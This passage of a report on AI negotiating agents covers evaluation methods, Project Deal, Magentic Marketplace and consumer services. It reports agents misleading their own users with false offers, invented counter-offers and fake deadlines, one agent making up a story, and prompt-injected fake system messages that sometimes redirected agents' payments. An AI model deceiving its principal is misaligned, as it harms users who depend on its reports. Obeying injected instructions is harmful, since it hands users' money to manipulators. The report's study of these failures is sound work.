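| Average saving over all 30 sessions | $60 | $33 |
| Share of the surplus over all sessions | 43% | 24% |

Agent B does worse with every kind of seller, but its completed deals are $23 cheaper on average. This is because it fails to buy from the sellers that charge more, and those sessions are left out of its average. Counting each failure as a saving of $0 corrects this. But if the other shop's laptop is worth 0.10 on the buyer's scale, each failure should count as 0.10 instead of zero.

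An agent with a good average can also fail often. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), from the May practice run, shows a plain Boulware agent in first place with an average of 5,075, even though it scored zero in at least a quarter of its sessions. The default agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. A company with a million customers might prefer the higher average, but a customer who needs one laptop by Friday might reasonably choose the default agent. The developer should therefore report the range of results as well as the average.

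Testing for limit breaches takes far more sessions than the other measures because breaches may be rare. If a buyer's agent exceeded its limit as often as the flagship models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to a loss (3 of 1,440 negotiations), a test of 100 sessions would have an 81% chance of finding no breaches. The developer would need about 1,440 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

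## What happened when agents dealt for people and in trial markets

Most tests of buying agents use invented buyers and goods, but Anthropic's Project Deal used real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude traded for 69 of the company's employees. It first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and their answers became their agents' instructions. Each employee started with $100, and after the trading ended, Anthropic paid out their remaining balance as a gift card.

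The agents traded in ordinary English on the messaging platform Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants did not know about this difference. They carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

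Having Opus instead of Haiku made these differences:

| Measure | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

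The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with Opus saved roughly 12%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives a much smaller figure for the retail study by Zhu and colleagues, where a weaker buying agent cost the buyer about 2%. Part of the gap may be because used goods sold between colleagues have no list price to keep the two sides' offers close. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good trading partners.

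The participants did not seem to notice the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They answered after seeing their results from all four markets, so they had some chance to compare. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With 28 people, a real preference of that size would fail to reach statistical significance more than 80% of the time, so this ranking is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference.

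Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and it made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others (p = 0.778). That implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so hard bargaining might still have saved buyers about $3, as much as the better model did. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but these figures don't establish that for buyers.

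One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste accurately, but the interview had covered too little of what he owned, and he had no chance to stop the purchase. Another agent made up a story about moving house while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and they had to meet to exchange the goods. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, and no firms took part. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. This shows that people liked it, but a firm with 500 laptops to sell would bargain harder than a colleague selling unwanted belongings.

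### When the user stays involved

Anthropic does not recommend excluding people from negotiations in real use. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied what user involvement changes by running 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a car and of a bicycle. In some sessions, the agent worked alone with its user's preferences in its prompt. In others, a language model played the user, and the agent had to learn the preferences by talking to this user, could ask more questions during the negotiation, and needed approval for the final deal.

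Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average and usually made bolder opening offers. If the user took part only in the first conversation, the gain was 7.0%. If the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. The results varied widely by game. An active user added about 36% in a simple negotiation over the price of one item, but only 1.4% in the car sale.

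However, in 14.3% of the games with an active user, agents misled the person they represented. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counter-offers that they had not sent, or gave the user two minutes to object although the game had no time limit. Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled too. None of this correlated with payouts, so a good price does not show that an agent was honest with its user. When the laptop buyer's agent asks for her approval, the screen should therefore show the firm's confirmed offer, not just the agent's summary.

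### People who write their own instructions

In Project Deal, Claude turned interviews into instructions for the agents, whereas participants in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) wrote the instructions themselves. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. The agents bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry. A seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 their two agents gained on average.

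Everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car, but their agents' results differed widely. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, reports that 73% of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. Demographics, personality, negotiation experience and other measured traits explained about 17%, and the text of the instructions explained 63%, though these shares overlap. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

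eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, from a company that sells simulated shoppers, gives further details of the study. About 300 people wrote instructions and another 300 or so bargained in person. In person, 35% of deals split the money equally, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. Women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but their selling agents did better than men's. The agents did not know who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from the text.

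These results seem to contradict Project Deal, where instructions had little visible effect and the model mattered. Imas and colleagues found that switching to better models changed little. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Anthropic sorted people only by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining, while Imas and colleagues looked at whole strategies, including the opening price, the size of concessions and when to walk away. Their participants could also rehearse, and may have fixed problems that a weaker model would otherwise have caused.

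According to Bronevetsky, the study's guidance to participants described a list of strict price limits as bad instructions and a full account of strategy and aims as good ones. A laptop buyer who types in only "pay at most $900" is therefore likely to do worse than one who can describe how to bargain. A service can spare buyers from having to describe a strategy by having ordinary code choose the offers, or by writing and testing the strategy for them.

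However, an agent that knows more about a consumer can reveal how much she is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, agents bought headphones for imaginary consumers whose spending limits ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents had only a description of the consumer's life, with no dollar figure, while others had only a confidential budget. A second model then read each conversation and guessed the consumer's limit. For each $100 increase in the true limit, the guess rose by an average of $100 when the agent had a description, but only $21 when it had a confidential budget.

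Deleting clues such as the consumer's occupation from the conversations hardly helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed what kind of consumer it represented. An agent for a frequent business traveller, for example, asks about different things than an agent for a student. The researchers had written each consumer's description to suggest a particular spending level, so real people's spending may be harder to infer. The part of the agent that talks to the firm may need to know that a laptop must run design software, but not that the buyer is a surgeon.

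### Microsoft's trial market

A buyer's agent also has to decide which firms to approach. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft released in November 2025 to test this. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents could search, send messages and pay, while the firms' agents answered questions and sent priced proposals. The agents could haggle, but the results mostly concern how well the customers' agents chose among firms.

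Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The benefit to the customer was

utility = value × fit − price

The value was twice the usual price, and fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. For a dish that usually costs $11, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If she requires live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it, she loses $9 because the purchase is useless to her.

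When the market showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, although the leading companies' models still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest firm with the right items and ignoring the other requirements. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three cut the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few firms, no matter how many they could see.

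The agents also tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. Taking the first offer can be sensible when more offers are hard to get, but here an agent only had to send a message to get another. An agent buying a laptop this way might pay $890 to the first shop that replied and miss an offer of $840 a few seconds later. Firms would then gain more from replying quickly than from cutting their prices. A developer can prevent such early purchases with code that blocks payment until several offers have arrived or a set time has passed.

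Bansal and colleagues also let firms put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some firms claimed awards or 50,000 happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most extreme text was a fake emergency system message with instructions to avoid all competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the fake emergency message sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and they often sent all their payments to the dishonest firm when its text contained hidden instructions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should repeat the tests on current ones.

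### What consumers can use in late 2026

Many services sold as money-saving agents do not haggle. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from November 2026, describes a San Francisco mother of twins who has an agent called Fo return her online purchases. The agent got back $250 that shops already owed her for returned goods, without negotiating a better price. It also saved her about 40 minutes by booking an appointment with her electric company.

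Shopping agents find a product and buy it at the shop's price. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, can search Amazon and place an order. Such an agent may save its user a lot by finding a cheaper shop, which is the only saving available for most consumer goods. It needs the search rules described earlier, but not a concession schedule.

Haggling makes more sense for cars and phone or internet contracts, where sellers often give discounts to people who ask. Services that negotiate household bills existed before language models, and many employ people to make the calls and charge customers a share of the saving. In December 2022, the company DoNotPay published a demonstration in which its chatbot got $120 a year off a Comcast internet bill. The company chose this example, so it shows that a discount is possible but not how often customers get one.

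Quigley, a co-founder of Impel, which sells AI to car dealers, describes a test at Mark Miller Subaru in Salt Lake City in May 2026. The general manager built an agent to shop at his own dealership without telling the sales staff, who negotiated with it for four hours without realising it was a machine. An agent can evidently keep up a long negotiation with professionals, but the test is weak evidence of how much a customer would save, because the agent was used by a manager testing his own staff.

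In another case, the agent worked for the firm. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) describes a man who thought he had outbargained a salesman but had been dealing with an AI that overpaid him. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026), which is probably about the same case, reports that a dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because it was too generous. A buyer's agent should therefore get the firm to confirm a surprisingly good price before its user turns down other offers.

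Bargaining between two agents over a car is still mostly a prediction. Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026) reports that Yossi Levi, founder of the trade publication Car Dealership Guy, expects it by 2029. He imagines the customer's agent passing vehicle preferences and financing details to the dealer's agent. The financing details would help the dealer work out what the customer could afford, so the customer's agent should settle the car's price before sharing them.

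### How firms respond

Large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already have their own negotiating agents (MIT Sloan, 2026). Walmart's agent negotiates contracts with suppliers too numerous for its staff to handle individually (Vaccaro and colleagues). Firms are also building agents that deal with the public, such as the one described in *Salt Lake car dealership develops original AI concierge, saving trip to store* (Oguinye, 2026). A company that has learned to bargain with thousands of suppliers could use the same skills on shoppers.

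A firm can also try to keep consumers' agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, arguing that Comet entered its store without permission while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, and a federal judge blocked the agent. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) reports that an appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026. The court reasoned that the agent acts only on its user's instructions, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". In September the court refused to rehear the matter, but the underlying case continues. The dispute is about access to the store, so even if Perplexity wins, Amazon will have no duty to bargain with anyone's agent.

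The third response is to charge different shoppers different prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said it had set the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the report. A shopper who sees only $4.79 can't tell whether the price is random or personalised. The headphone experiment suggests that a firm could personalise prices using only its conversation with a shopper's agent.

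An agent can protect its user by asking for a price before revealing anything about her, and by checking the same product from a separate session not linked to her account. It should also tell her which options it rejected. Manchon points out that people who search Amazon directly can at least scroll past the sponsored products, but if they send an agent, they get a short list and can't see what it left out or why.

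### Judging whether the agent did well

Project Deal's ratings show why a provider can't rely on satisfaction surveys. The seller who got $38 for the bike might have been perfectly happy without knowing that another agent could get $65. Satisfaction still matters, since a user may care about how her agent treated people, but she needs other evidence about the money. For an agent that bought the laptop at $850, the comparisons might look like this:

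| Comparison | Suppose the result is | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,000 | The $150 discount says little, because she could have paid $900 elsewhere |
| Best alternative on the same day | $900 | The deal saved her $50 |
| Same agent, repeated runs | $848 on average | $850 is a normal result for this agent |
| Different agent, same purchase | $828 on average | A better agent would have saved about $20 more |

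Someone other than the agent should look up the best alternative available when the deal closed, because an agent that missed better offers will make its own deal look better than it was. If the other shop had cut its price to $840 that morning, she overpaid by $10 when she bought at $850. The provider's fee also reduces the saving.

The comparison must include whether the buyer needed the product. The duplicate snowboard may have been cheap, but under Microsoft's formula its fit was zero and the buyer lost the whole price. A provider can check this by counting returns and asking customers a month later whether they still use what they bought.

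A single purchase says little about an agent's skill, because the same agent may pay $820 one day and $870 the next. A consumer cannot buy her laptop 50 times, but the provider can rerun the negotiation against simulated sellers, or compare many customers who bought similar laptops. The number of runs each agent needs for a reliable comparison is roughly

n = 16 · (standard deviation / difference)²

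If prices vary with a standard deviation of $30, an 80% chance of detecting a $10 difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level requires about 144 runs of each. Detecting a $30 difference with the same probability requires 16 runs of each.

Trying a different agent is the most informative test, because repeated runs of a poor agent only show that it is consistently poor. Anthropic did this by giving the same person Opus in one market and Haiku in another. A provider could randomly assign its customers one of two agents and publish the average saving for each, including failed talks in the average. A consumer can run a rougher test by having a second agent, with no authority to buy, collect quotes before the first agent accepts an offer. Sending both agents to the same firm could backfire, because the firm might mistake them for two rival customers and hold its price.

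Consumer organisations could adapt the Instacart test for agents. Volunteers would have several agents bargain for the same product at the same moment, so that price changes over time could not explain any differences between the prices they got. Half the volunteers could give a wealthy-sounding description of themselves and half a modest one, which would show whether the firm was charging by apparent wealth. The testers should also read the transcripts because, as Pan and colleagues found, prices alone do not show whether an agent lied to its user.
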